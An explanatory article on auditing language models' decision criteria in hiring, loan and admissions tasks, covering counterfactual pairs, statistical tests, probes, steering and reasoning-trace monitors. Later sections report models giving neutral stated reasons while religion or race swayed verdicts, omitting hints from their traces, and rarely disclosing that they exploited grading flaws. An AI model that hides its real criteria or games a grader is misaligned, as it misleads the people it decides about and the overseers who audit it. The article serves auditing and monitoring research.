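# Detecting and steering the decision criteria of language models with reasoning traces, linear probes and mechanistic interpretability

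## What a decision criterion is and where to look for it

A large language model is a program that reads a text and continues it piece by piece. The continuation can be an essay or a single word such as "approve" or "reject", and companies already use such models to sort people. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites recruiting start-ups and established job platforms, including LinkedIn and Indeed. Research on decision criteria studies which features of a case affect a model's decision, whether the model's explanation mentions them, and how an engineer can change them. It draws on audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched résumés that differ only in a name, and on interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

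Suppose a model acting as a loan officer rejects an application and writes that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is too high. The explanation is plausible, since human lenders use the same ratio, but the ratio may not have decided the outcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case with Claude Sonnet 4. The model received two versions of an application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, so the debt ratio was the same in both. It rejected one and approved the other. It described the debt ratio as insurmountable when explaining the rejection, wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio when explaining the approval, and mentioned religion in neither explanation.

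The *verdict* is the model's final decision, here approve or reject. The *stated reason* is the reason given in the accompanying text, here the debt ratio. A *decision criterion* is a feature of the case that systematically changes the verdict when it alone changes. Two inputs that differ only in the criterion under test form a *counterfactual pair*, and the pair is *discordant* if the verdicts differ. Religion is a criterion in the loan case because, across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.0 points. One discordant pair could not have established this, since the model picks its words with some randomness and might give the same application different verdicts on two runs.

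The debt ratio may well be a criterion too, but this experiment did not vary it. One could test it by holding religion fixed and raising the ratio. The pair shows only that the ratio does not explain why one version failed and the other passed, since it was the same in both. A model can have many criteria for one kind of decision, and a weak criterion presumably changes the outcome only when the others leave the case close.

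Calling a feature a criterion doesn't imply that it should or shouldn't count. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved loan applications written in formal language 4.4 percentage points more often than the same applications in casual language. Formality is a criterion here whether or not a lender would defend using it. The definition's requirement that the feature change "alone" is harder to meet. Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymised résumés, using Howard University and Morehouse College to signal Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones, and the models' decisions shifted. But as they acknowledge, a college also signals prestige and region, so the edit changed more than one feature.

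### Three places to look

A model's behaviour, meaning which verdicts it gives for which inputs, can show that a feature changes the verdict, but not how. The *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), the text that the model writes before its verdict, can show which features the model gives as reasons. The activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes, can show which features it encodes. Altering the activations can also show which of these features the verdict depends on.

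Anyone who can send a model queries can test its behaviour and read whatever trace it returns, which is how Arcuschin and colleagues could study seven models from several companies. They monitor the trace as an output and don't assume that it records the computation. Reading activations requires the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, so most of that work uses openly released models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Outsiders cannot read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, so the evidence in the loan case comes from its behaviour and trace.

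### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write it, leaving out some normalisation, a layer takes the vector x and computes

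x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An *activation*, unless stated otherwise, is the value of that sum at one layer for one token, typically a vector of several thousand numbers. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at the latest token. If a sentence on religion near the top of an application affects whether the model writes "reject" at the end, it does so through these vectors, which is why researchers search them.

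Many researchers suppose that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in this space, meaning that activations for one kind of applicant lie further along some vector than activations for another kind. A *linear probe* is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples without changing the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weights also form a vector, so a probe that works supplies a candidate direction. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

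*Steering* changes an activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the *steering vector* and α a number that sets the strength. Suppose an imaginary model's activations have two numbers, and a probe for approval has weights v = (1, 0.5), where a positive score means "approve". The activation h = (1, −3) scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, a rejection. Steering with α = 2 gives h' = (1, −3) + (2, 1) = (3, −2), which scores 3 − 1 = 2, an approval.

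Adding a probe's own direction always raises the probe's score, whatever the model does afterwards. The experiment therefore runs the remaining layers from h' and checks whether the model's verdict changes too. A second vector, (−0.5, 1), is perpendicular to v and has the same length. With α = 2 it moves h to (0, −1), which disturbs the activation just as much but leaves the score at −0.5. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used random vectors of this kind as a control. They needed a control because a model too disturbed to reason guesses instead, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task changes about half of all verdicts.

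Any work with traces needs to distinguish between instruction-tuned and reasoning models. *Instruction-tuned* models are trained to follow requests, and they reason in writing mainly when the prompt asks for it, for instance with "Let's think step by step". *Reasoning models* have had further training, usually by rewarding correct answers, that leads them to write a long trace unprompted. This extra training does not necessarily make a model disclose more of its criteria. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an instruction-tuned relative, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on loan decisions, and found that both had the same number of criteria that affected the verdict but did not appear among the stated reasons.

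### Influence, citation, decodability and use

The sentence "the model takes religion into account" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that religion changes the verdict (influence), that religion appears in the trace as a reason (citation), that a probe can recover religion from the activations (decodability), or that the model's computation relies on the direction the probe found (use).

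A feature can influence a model's decision without being cited in the reasoning trace. When Arcuschin and colleagues added fluent Spanish to résumés for a technical job that did not ask for languages, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate rose by 4.0 percentage points. In the pair of résumés they print, the approving trace lists bilingualism among the candidate's strengths. The criterion is *verbalised* in that trace, because it is cited as a reason and not merely repeated from the résumé. Across all discordant pairs, where the two résumés received different decisions, the traces cited it in only 11.8% of cases. A trace can also cite a feature that did not influence the decision. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, often mentions an applicant's background but dismisses it as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as verbalisation, which suits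 an auditor who wants the feature flagged but leaves open whether the disclaimer is true.

Decoding a property with a probe is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is, because the two correlate. Even when a probe has found the right property, later layers may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about what a model uses. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

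Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far the features a probe detects overlap with the features that affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and used an existing probe that reads a statement's truth from the activations. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large set. They ranked these features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly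 only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The 27% figure somewhat overstates the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the rates were 12.2% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe's own and 1.0% for random ones. The features that only the probe favours therefore have some effect, and the gap between them and the shared features is modest outside the data used for the ranking. Even so, alignment with a probe remains a poor guide to what drives the answer.

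The best evidence that models use a criterion, in the sense of the loan case, comes from Karvonen and Marks. They used a separate set of synthetic texts to locate directions for race and gender in the activations of several open models, then neutralised those directions while the models screened real résumés. Differences in interview rates that had reached 12 percentage points typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The differences should have remained if the models were not using the information along those directions. In their reasoning traces, the models justified the skewed decisions in neutral terms, with no hint that race or gender had played a part.

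A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that a direction found by a linear classifier may play a part in a model's reasoning and still work poorly for steering it. When Cox and colleagues extended their experiments to a reasoning model, neither the probe direction nor the random control flipped many answers. The model may have made its decision elsewhere or later, or the intervention may have been too weak to have an effect.

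### Probes for the verdict and probes for the criterion

A probe learns whatever its labels encode, and this literature uses two different kinds of label. A *verdict probe* is trained on the model's own decision. Cox and colleagues built such probes for five instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. On judging whether an act is socially acceptable, the probes predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of at least 0.993 for every model. On logical deduction the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88, which is consistent with written reasoning generally improving accuracy most on that task. The order of options A and B was random, and the labels followed the meaning of the answer rather than its letter, so the probes could not succeed by learning a preference for one letter.

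A verdict probe of this kind might show that a loan model is leaning towards "reject" before it has mentioned the debt ratio, but not whether the ratio, the applicant's religion or a spelling mistake is the reason. That requires a *criterion probe*, whose labels describe the case, such as whether the applicant belongs to a minority religion. The race and gender directions of Karvonen and Marks are of this type, although they computed them from the difference between two groups' average activations. A criterion probe doesn't by itself indicate which way the verdict will go, and it can detect only what somebody thought to label.

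A criterion and a verdict are easy to confuse when their labels overlap. In the social acceptability task, the models' answers after a trace were correct 81 to 89% of the time, so "the model will answer acceptable" and "the act is acceptable" are nearly the same label, and a probe trained on either will pick up much of the other. Separating the criterion from the verdict requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. Counterfactual pairs provide many such cases, since 80 to 95% of them kept the same verdict in the experiments of Arcuschin and colleagues. On such a pair, changing the sentence on religion should change the output of a probe that has learned religion, but not that of a probe that has learned the verdict.

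## Establishing which criteria change the decision

Behavioural testing comes before the other methods because only a model's decisions can show whether a criterion changes them. For example, a trace monitor may report that religion played no part in a loan decision while a probe finds religion clearly represented in the activations. We cannot tell which result is misleading without knowing whether religion changes the decision.

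Counting how often a model mentions a feature cannot replace testing whether that feature changes its decision, because the count can overstate the feature's influence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in 92 to 97% of its written rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

### Writing the pairs

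Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole procedure and ran it on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B.

To find candidate criteria, they first sorted the inputs for each task into ten clusters of similar texts, took three inputs from each cluster, and asked OpenAI's o3 which features might sway a biased human evaluator. Since o3 saw only these 30 inputs and none of the verdicts, it could not tailor its suggestions to chance patterns in the data later used to test them. For each candidate, o3 also wrote one instruction for strengthening the feature and one for weakening it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rewrote each input once with each instruction to produce the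 counterfactual pair.

Many such pairs change more than they should. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated up to 100 pairs per candidate on a five-point scale, and a candidate passed if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. The debt-to-income ratio passed easily because the edit replaced 12.4% with 39.6% and changed nothing else in the application. School prestige failed because the edit replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. The filter removed 235 of 556 candidates. One researcher rated 75 pairs by hand and came within one point of GPT-5.2 on 80% of them.

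The filter can exclude criteria that the models may use. In hiring, the candidate criterion of age had no acceptable pairs, because the edits that made applicants look older also gave them more experience. It was therefore never tested on the models, so the results don't show whether they count age.

### Counting discordant pairs

Each model gave one verdict on each version. Pairs with the same verdict twice carry no information about direction, so the analysis rests on the discordant ones. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, c the number in which it accepts only the version without it, and n the number of all pairs. The effect size is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

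Δ = (b − c) / n

If the feature has no effect, a discordant pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A split of 12 to 8 gives 0.8, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. A split of 120 to 80 has the same proportions but gives 8, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.6% of the time.

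Testing many candidates makes false positives likely. For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, 84 candidates entered the statistical test, and at the usual 5% level about four of them would pass by chance even if none had any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each one had to reach p < 0.0006. They also tested in stages, starting with 200 inputs and adding more. Because each extra look at the data is another chance for a false positive, they set much stricter thresholds for the early stages. They dropped a candidate once its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, and the whole study cost roughly $5,000.

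The effect of religion was 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 loan applications, with p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷. The counts of discordant pairs, b and c, are missing, but one can estimate them. A 3.7-point effect on 2,500 pairs means that b and c differ by about 92.5. The p-value corresponds to a χ² of about 24.1, so b + c is 92.5² / 24.1, or roughly 355. The split would then be about 224 to 131 in favour of applicants from minority religions.

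This reconstruction assumes 2,500 pairs, which is doubtful. Arcuschin and colleagues give that figure beside their printed example, but their results table marks the religion test as stopped early, and the published interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points is too wide for 2,500 pairs. The ethnicity test on the same model stopped at 1,490 pairs. If the religion test also stopped there, about 126 pairs were discordant, split 91 to 35. The p-value is the same either way, so the evidence against chance is equally strong.

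The interval is also wider than necessary because the Agresti–Caffo method ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of verdicts as coming from separate groups of applicants. An interval that used the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points on either reconstruction. Ignoring the pairing probably explains why 17 of the study's 52 significant findings have published intervals that include zero.

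### What the models used and did not cite

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for criteria that the models leave out of their reasons, so they discarded any candidate that a model cited in more than 30% of its responses. They applied this threshold first to responses to unedited inputs and then to responses on discordant pairs, where the edit flipped the decision. Religion passed because Claude cited it in only 12.4% of responses on discordant pairs. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response cited the criterion. It agreed with two human annotators on 84% of a sample of 100, and its errors were more often citations that the humans did not see than citations it missed. The exact threshold matters little because most candidates were cited either in over half of the responses on discordant pairs or hardly at all.

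The 52 findings range from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. Several findings can share a criterion. Gender in hiring, for example, appears in six versions. Some change the pronouns, some change the first name, and some add "male" or "female" before a job title.

| Task | Favoured feature | Models | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black, or a name associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
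| Hiring | Fluent Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Flawless English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favours women, and every ethnic effect favours the minority. The race and gender results in hiring agree with those of Karvonen and Marks, who used the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected but have no direct evidence for this.

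The table omits the criteria with the largest effects because the models' responses cited them. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the city of the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one test, and every response in the pairs where the decision changed discussed location. Flawless English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, and the responses cited it 79% of the time. Responses in loan decisions almost never mentioned it, so an auditor has to repeat the test for each task.

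For six of the models (all but Grok), Arcuschin and colleagues break down the combinations of candidate and model that yielded no reported effect. Only 17% failed to reach significance, while 36% were dropped because the model cited the candidate on flipped pairs and 47% because it already cited the candidate on unedited inputs. The pipeline never tested the 47% for influence, so nobody knows which of those cited reasons change verdicts. Finding all of a model's criteria would require switching off the citation filter and testing these too.

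To test whether the pipeline finds criteria that a model really uses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either hide the preference or state it openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences, always with the right direction, and filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the preference.

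They also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, since strict thresholds suppress borderline findings. That makes the number of criteria a lower bound, but the effect sizes are probably overestimates. They estimate that the design reliably detects effects of 4 to 5 points, so a true effect of 2 or 3 points passes the thresholds mainly when chance has inflated the measurement, and a repeat would tend to find a smaller effect.

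### Separating the criterion from its wording

Changing "he" to "she" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording, which can itself affect a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

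Yang and colleagues compare each edit they test with a control, a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. The shares must match because paraphrases that change more of the text flip more verdicts. On one triage question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. They used this control to reanalyse a study of gender and writing style in medical triage, with two Llama models. The edit's effect exceeded the paraphrase's in only 5 of 120 tests, all of them for emotive language on the smaller model. Running the same prompt several times to measure the model's randomness is not a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than this randomness, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not exceed that of a paraphrase.

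A null result of this kind means that the test could not distinguish the effect from that of rewording. The effect may still exist. The triage data had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can itself change the meaning of a clinical note, so other edits need a larger effect to be distinguished from paraphrasing.

This criticism applies more to flip rates than to McNemar's test. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, whereas McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between them. General sensitivity to wording should turn about as many rejections into approvals as the reverse, which increases b and c about equally and makes a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues' own results show why direction matters. When they swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses, Qwen3-32B changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Yet the swap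 to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a shift too small to change most answers.

Tracking the direction of decision changes does not help when the wording itself pushes the decision one way. In Arcuschin and colleagues' formality example, the casual applicant wants a loan to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a holiday that lets his family recharge. A lender might favour the mention of a family regardless of tone. A control would state the same facts in both versions.

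The format of the audit can also affect the results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which covers hiring, lending and medical triage, reports that the effects of the audit instrument are comparable to those of demographic bias. The paper's check on the wording of the instructions also had a confound.

### Withholding the evidence

Another approach removes all the evidence, rather than changing one piece of it as counterfactual pairs do, and measures how well the verdict can still be predicted. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to *LLM judges*, models that grade answers. They often grade against a *rubric*, a written requirement such as naming a standard drug and the right starting dose. The study used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. Four models supplied answers, and a small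 open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether each answer met each requirement.

They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's label from the text of the requirement, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy on held-out requirements was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on fails, so always guessing the more common label scores 0.5, even though that guess would have been right up to 89% of the time here.

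A classifier that sees only the rubric can therefore predict much of the judge's output. A judge that reads every answer could still be this predictable, because some requirements are hard to meet and their wording shows it. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and do not claim that the rubric's wording causes the verdict. In later work, a probe that predicts a judge's label from its activations may have picked up only the difficulty of the requirement, so researchers should compare its accuracy with that of a rubric-only classifier rather than with 0.5.

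To test whether the answer's quality affects the verdict, Bagaria and colleagues returned to counterfactual pairs. Another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy a requirement and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge passed only the good answer in 186 (37.7%), passed only the bad one in 88, and gave both the same verdict in 219. The good answers passed 20 percentage points more often, and McNemar's test on these counts gives a χ² of about 35 (p < 10⁻⁸). Answer quality is thus a criterion for this judge, but a much weaker one than it should be for a grader, and Bagaria and colleagues rightly take the results as a sign of poor reliability. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the model that wrote the answers did not satisfy or violate the requirement as intended.

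Reversing the requirement while keeping the same answer had even less effect. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. In most of the remaining cases, it failed the answer under both the original requirement and its opposite. This is sometimes correct, because an answer that gives no dose meets neither "gives the right dose" nor "gives a wrong dose".

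### What the pairs can miss

The procedure can find only criteria that a person or model has proposed, and a single run does not find all of those. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, the procedure found gender in every run but minority ethnicity in only two. Sample size also limits which effects it can detect. At a strict significance threshold of 0.001, if the two decisions differ in one pair out of five, 200 pairs are enough to reliably detect an effect of about 13 percentage points, and 1,600 pairs are enough to detect one of just under 5.

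A real effect can also be attributed to the wrong criterion. To test whether Spanish helped applicants as a language skill or as a sign of ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluent French, German or Mandarin to the same résumés and tested four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that ethnicity is part of what the Spanish edit conveys. The evidence is weak because there were only 200 pairs for each language and model, and no result remained significant after correction.

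Testing one feature at a time misses interactions. An employment gap might count only against women, or a criterion might affect decisions about nurses but not engineers. The hiring task used a single job description, so it could not have shown a difference between jobs. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 versions of each case.

Averages can also hide effects. Suppose a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, and each preference flips 60 verdicts. Then b and c are equal, the effect size is zero, and McNemar's test detects no effect. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) points out that audits with small samples lack the power to detect effects that vary between cases. It uses nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 résumés across 232 job titles. An auditor can test each subgroup separately, but each added test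 must be included in the correction for multiple comparisons, and each subgroup has fewer discordant pairs. An easier first check is to compare the feature's flip rate with that of a matched paraphrase. If the feature flips many more verdicts than the paraphrase but splits them evenly, it probably pushes verdicts in opposite directions in different cases.

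## Reading criteria in the reasoning trace

Reasoning traces are a good source of candidate criteria for behavioural tests, which examine one proposed criterion at a time. A single trace may mention several criteria, including some that nobody thought to test. The person or second model that reads the traces is called a trace monitor. In practice the monitor is nearly always a model, because an audit the size of the loan study produces thousands of traces.

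### Building a trace monitor

A monitor's designer has to choose whether it answers "Does this trace cite religion as a reason for the verdict?" or "Did religion change this verdict?" Human annotators can check answers to the first question by reading the same trace, but checking answers to the second requires counterfactual pairs.

The designer also decides what information the monitor receives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, compares three kinds of monitor. A trace-only monitor receives the input and the trace, an action-only monitor receives the input and what the model did, and a full-context monitor receives everything. For a loan model, the action would be the verdict and the accompanying explanation.

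All three arrangements give the monitor the input, which it needs to recognise indirect references. A trace might praise an applicant's "community ties" when only the application shows that the ties are to a mosque. But the monitor could also use the application to guess, for example by answering that religion changed the verdict whenever a minority religion is mentioned. Running the monitor on the application alone measures how well such guessing works, and only the improvement over that baseline comes from the trace.

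Searching a trace for the word "religion" doesn't show whether the model cited religion as a reason or only mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model may bring up a cue only while checking a finished answer, so they had a language model judge each trace instead. A workable rule for such a judge is to count a mention as a citation only if deleting it would remove a reason for or against the verdict. By this rule, "The applicant, a Hindu, earns $70,000" only mentions religion, while "her work for the temple shows that she is reliable" cites it.

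The rule does not settle some cases, such as Grok's dismissals of an applicant's background as irrelevant. It is safest to have the monitor report dismissals as a separate category and quote the passage it relied on, so that a person can check it in seconds.

These choices change the results considerably. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave citation rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On one type of cue, a suggestion from the user, two of the classifiers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.06. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

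κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so on that cue the two classifiers barely agreed more than chance would predict.

Researchers often validate a monitor by its raw agreement with human labels. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, and the judge in the loan study reached 84%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often traces cite the criterion. If 10% of traces cite it, a monitor that never reports a citation agrees with the annotators 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

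### Counting the errors

It is more informative to count the two kinds of error separately. The *true positive rate* is the share of citing traces that the monitor flags, and the *true negative rate* is the share of other traces that it leaves alone. Suppose a loan model cites religion in 1% of 10,000 traces, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
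|---|---|---|---|
| Trace cites religion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Trace does not cite religion | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct. The monitor rarely errs on any one trace, but there are 99 times as many traces that don't cite religion as traces that do, so its false alarms outnumber its hits. If the model cited religion in 20% of traces, the same monitor would produce 1,800 hits and 400 false alarms, and 82% of its flags would be correct.

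An auditor who simply reported the share of flagged traces would put the citation rate at 5.9%, almost six times too high. One can correct this if the error rates are known:

citation rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (true positive rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the right answer. However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. Estimating it at 6% instead of 5% makes the result negative. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 traces that humans have labelled as not citing the criterion, far more than the hundred or so that validation studies tend to use.

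Having people read all 585 flagged traces removes the false alarms and takes far less work than reading all 10,000. It doesn't find the ten misses, which are among the 9,415 unflagged traces, and a random sample of a hundred of those would probably contain none. One way to estimate the miss rate is to insert a sentence citing religion into real traces and count how often the monitor catches it. The estimate will be somewhat too low, since planted sentences tend to be more explicit than the ones models write.

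### Legibility, coverage and monitorability

A monitor can also fail because the trace is a poor record. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes two measures of trace quality, each on a scale from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the text. *Coverage* measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. The two are independent, so a trace in a language the user can't read scores 0 for legibility but can score 4 for coverage if a translation would reveal every step.

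Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign the scores. They first tested it on a worked chemistry problem, which they degraded by hand in stages, and adjusted the prompt until the scores matched their expectations. They then degraded a larger set of traces automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to half the maximum or less. Deleting paragraphs lowered the coverage score but mostly left legibility intact.

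On difficult science, mathematics and reasoning tests, five models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers to hard problems, because on an easy problem the trace may be a rationalisation of an answer the model reached without it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to traces from hiring or loan decisions, where choosing between "approve" and "reject" requires no long derivation. Cox and colleagues found that a probe could predict a model's verdicts on social acceptability almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning.

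More basically, coverage cannot show whether something other than the stated reasons also influenced the verdict, because it only measures whether those reasons are enough to reach it. In the loan example, the trace gives the debt ratio as the reason for rejection, which is enough for a reader to arrive at "reject". The trace could therefore score 4, even though the model approved the same application with a different religion.

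*Monitorability* is closer to what an auditor wants, because it measures how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a test suite for it in December 2025, and the Astra system card uses that suite. In its *intervention* tests, which correspond to detecting a decision criterion, researchers change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change influenced the answer. In *process* tests, the monitor must identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In *outcome* tests, it must identify a property of the result, such as whether the model wrote code that cheats on its grading.

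OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean² (the geometric mean squared), which is the product of the true positive and true negative rates. The imaginary loan monitor would score 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, a coin toss would score 0.25, and a monitor that never flags anything would score 0. Like balanced accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how rare the criterion is, so a monitor can score 0.855 even if 85% of its flags are wrong.

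The labels for influence in intervention tests are also noisy. On one reconstruction of the loan result, 91 discordant pairs favoured the minority religion and 35 went the other way. If those 35 were random flips, roughly 35 of the 91 were too, and a monitor that correctly reported no influence in them would still be marked wrong. OpenAI does not report an intervention result when fewer than 10% of instances show a detectable effect. The criteria in the loan and hiring audits, which moved acceptance by 1.5 to 6 points, would probably fall below that threshold, so good scores on the suite are little evidence that monitors can detect criteria this weak.

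### The hint test

The most common intervention test plants a criterion strong enough to avoid much of this noise. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for instance a sentence attributing option B to a Stanford professor. If the model switches to B, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

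acknowledgement rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted option

Some switches will still be accidental. With four options, a switch caused only by the change in wording should land on each of the three remaining options about equally often. If 20 answers in total move to the two options that weren't hinted at, then about 10 of the moves to the hinted option are presumably accidental too. The hint didn't influence those answers, so nothing relevant is missing from a trace that doesn't mention it.

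The best-known results date from 2025. Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a related experiment, models that learned to exploit flaws in their grading through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

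Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints were a suggestion from the user, an appeal to consistency, a visual pattern, an answer in the metadata, a chance to game the grader, and information obtained unethically. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs (29%).

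The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young had expected models to acknowledge metadata and grader hints least often, but the lowest rates were for appeals to consistency (35.5%) and suggestions from the user (53.9%). These rates are mostly higher than the 2025 rates, though the comparison is rough because changing the classifier alone can move a rate by more than ten percentage points.

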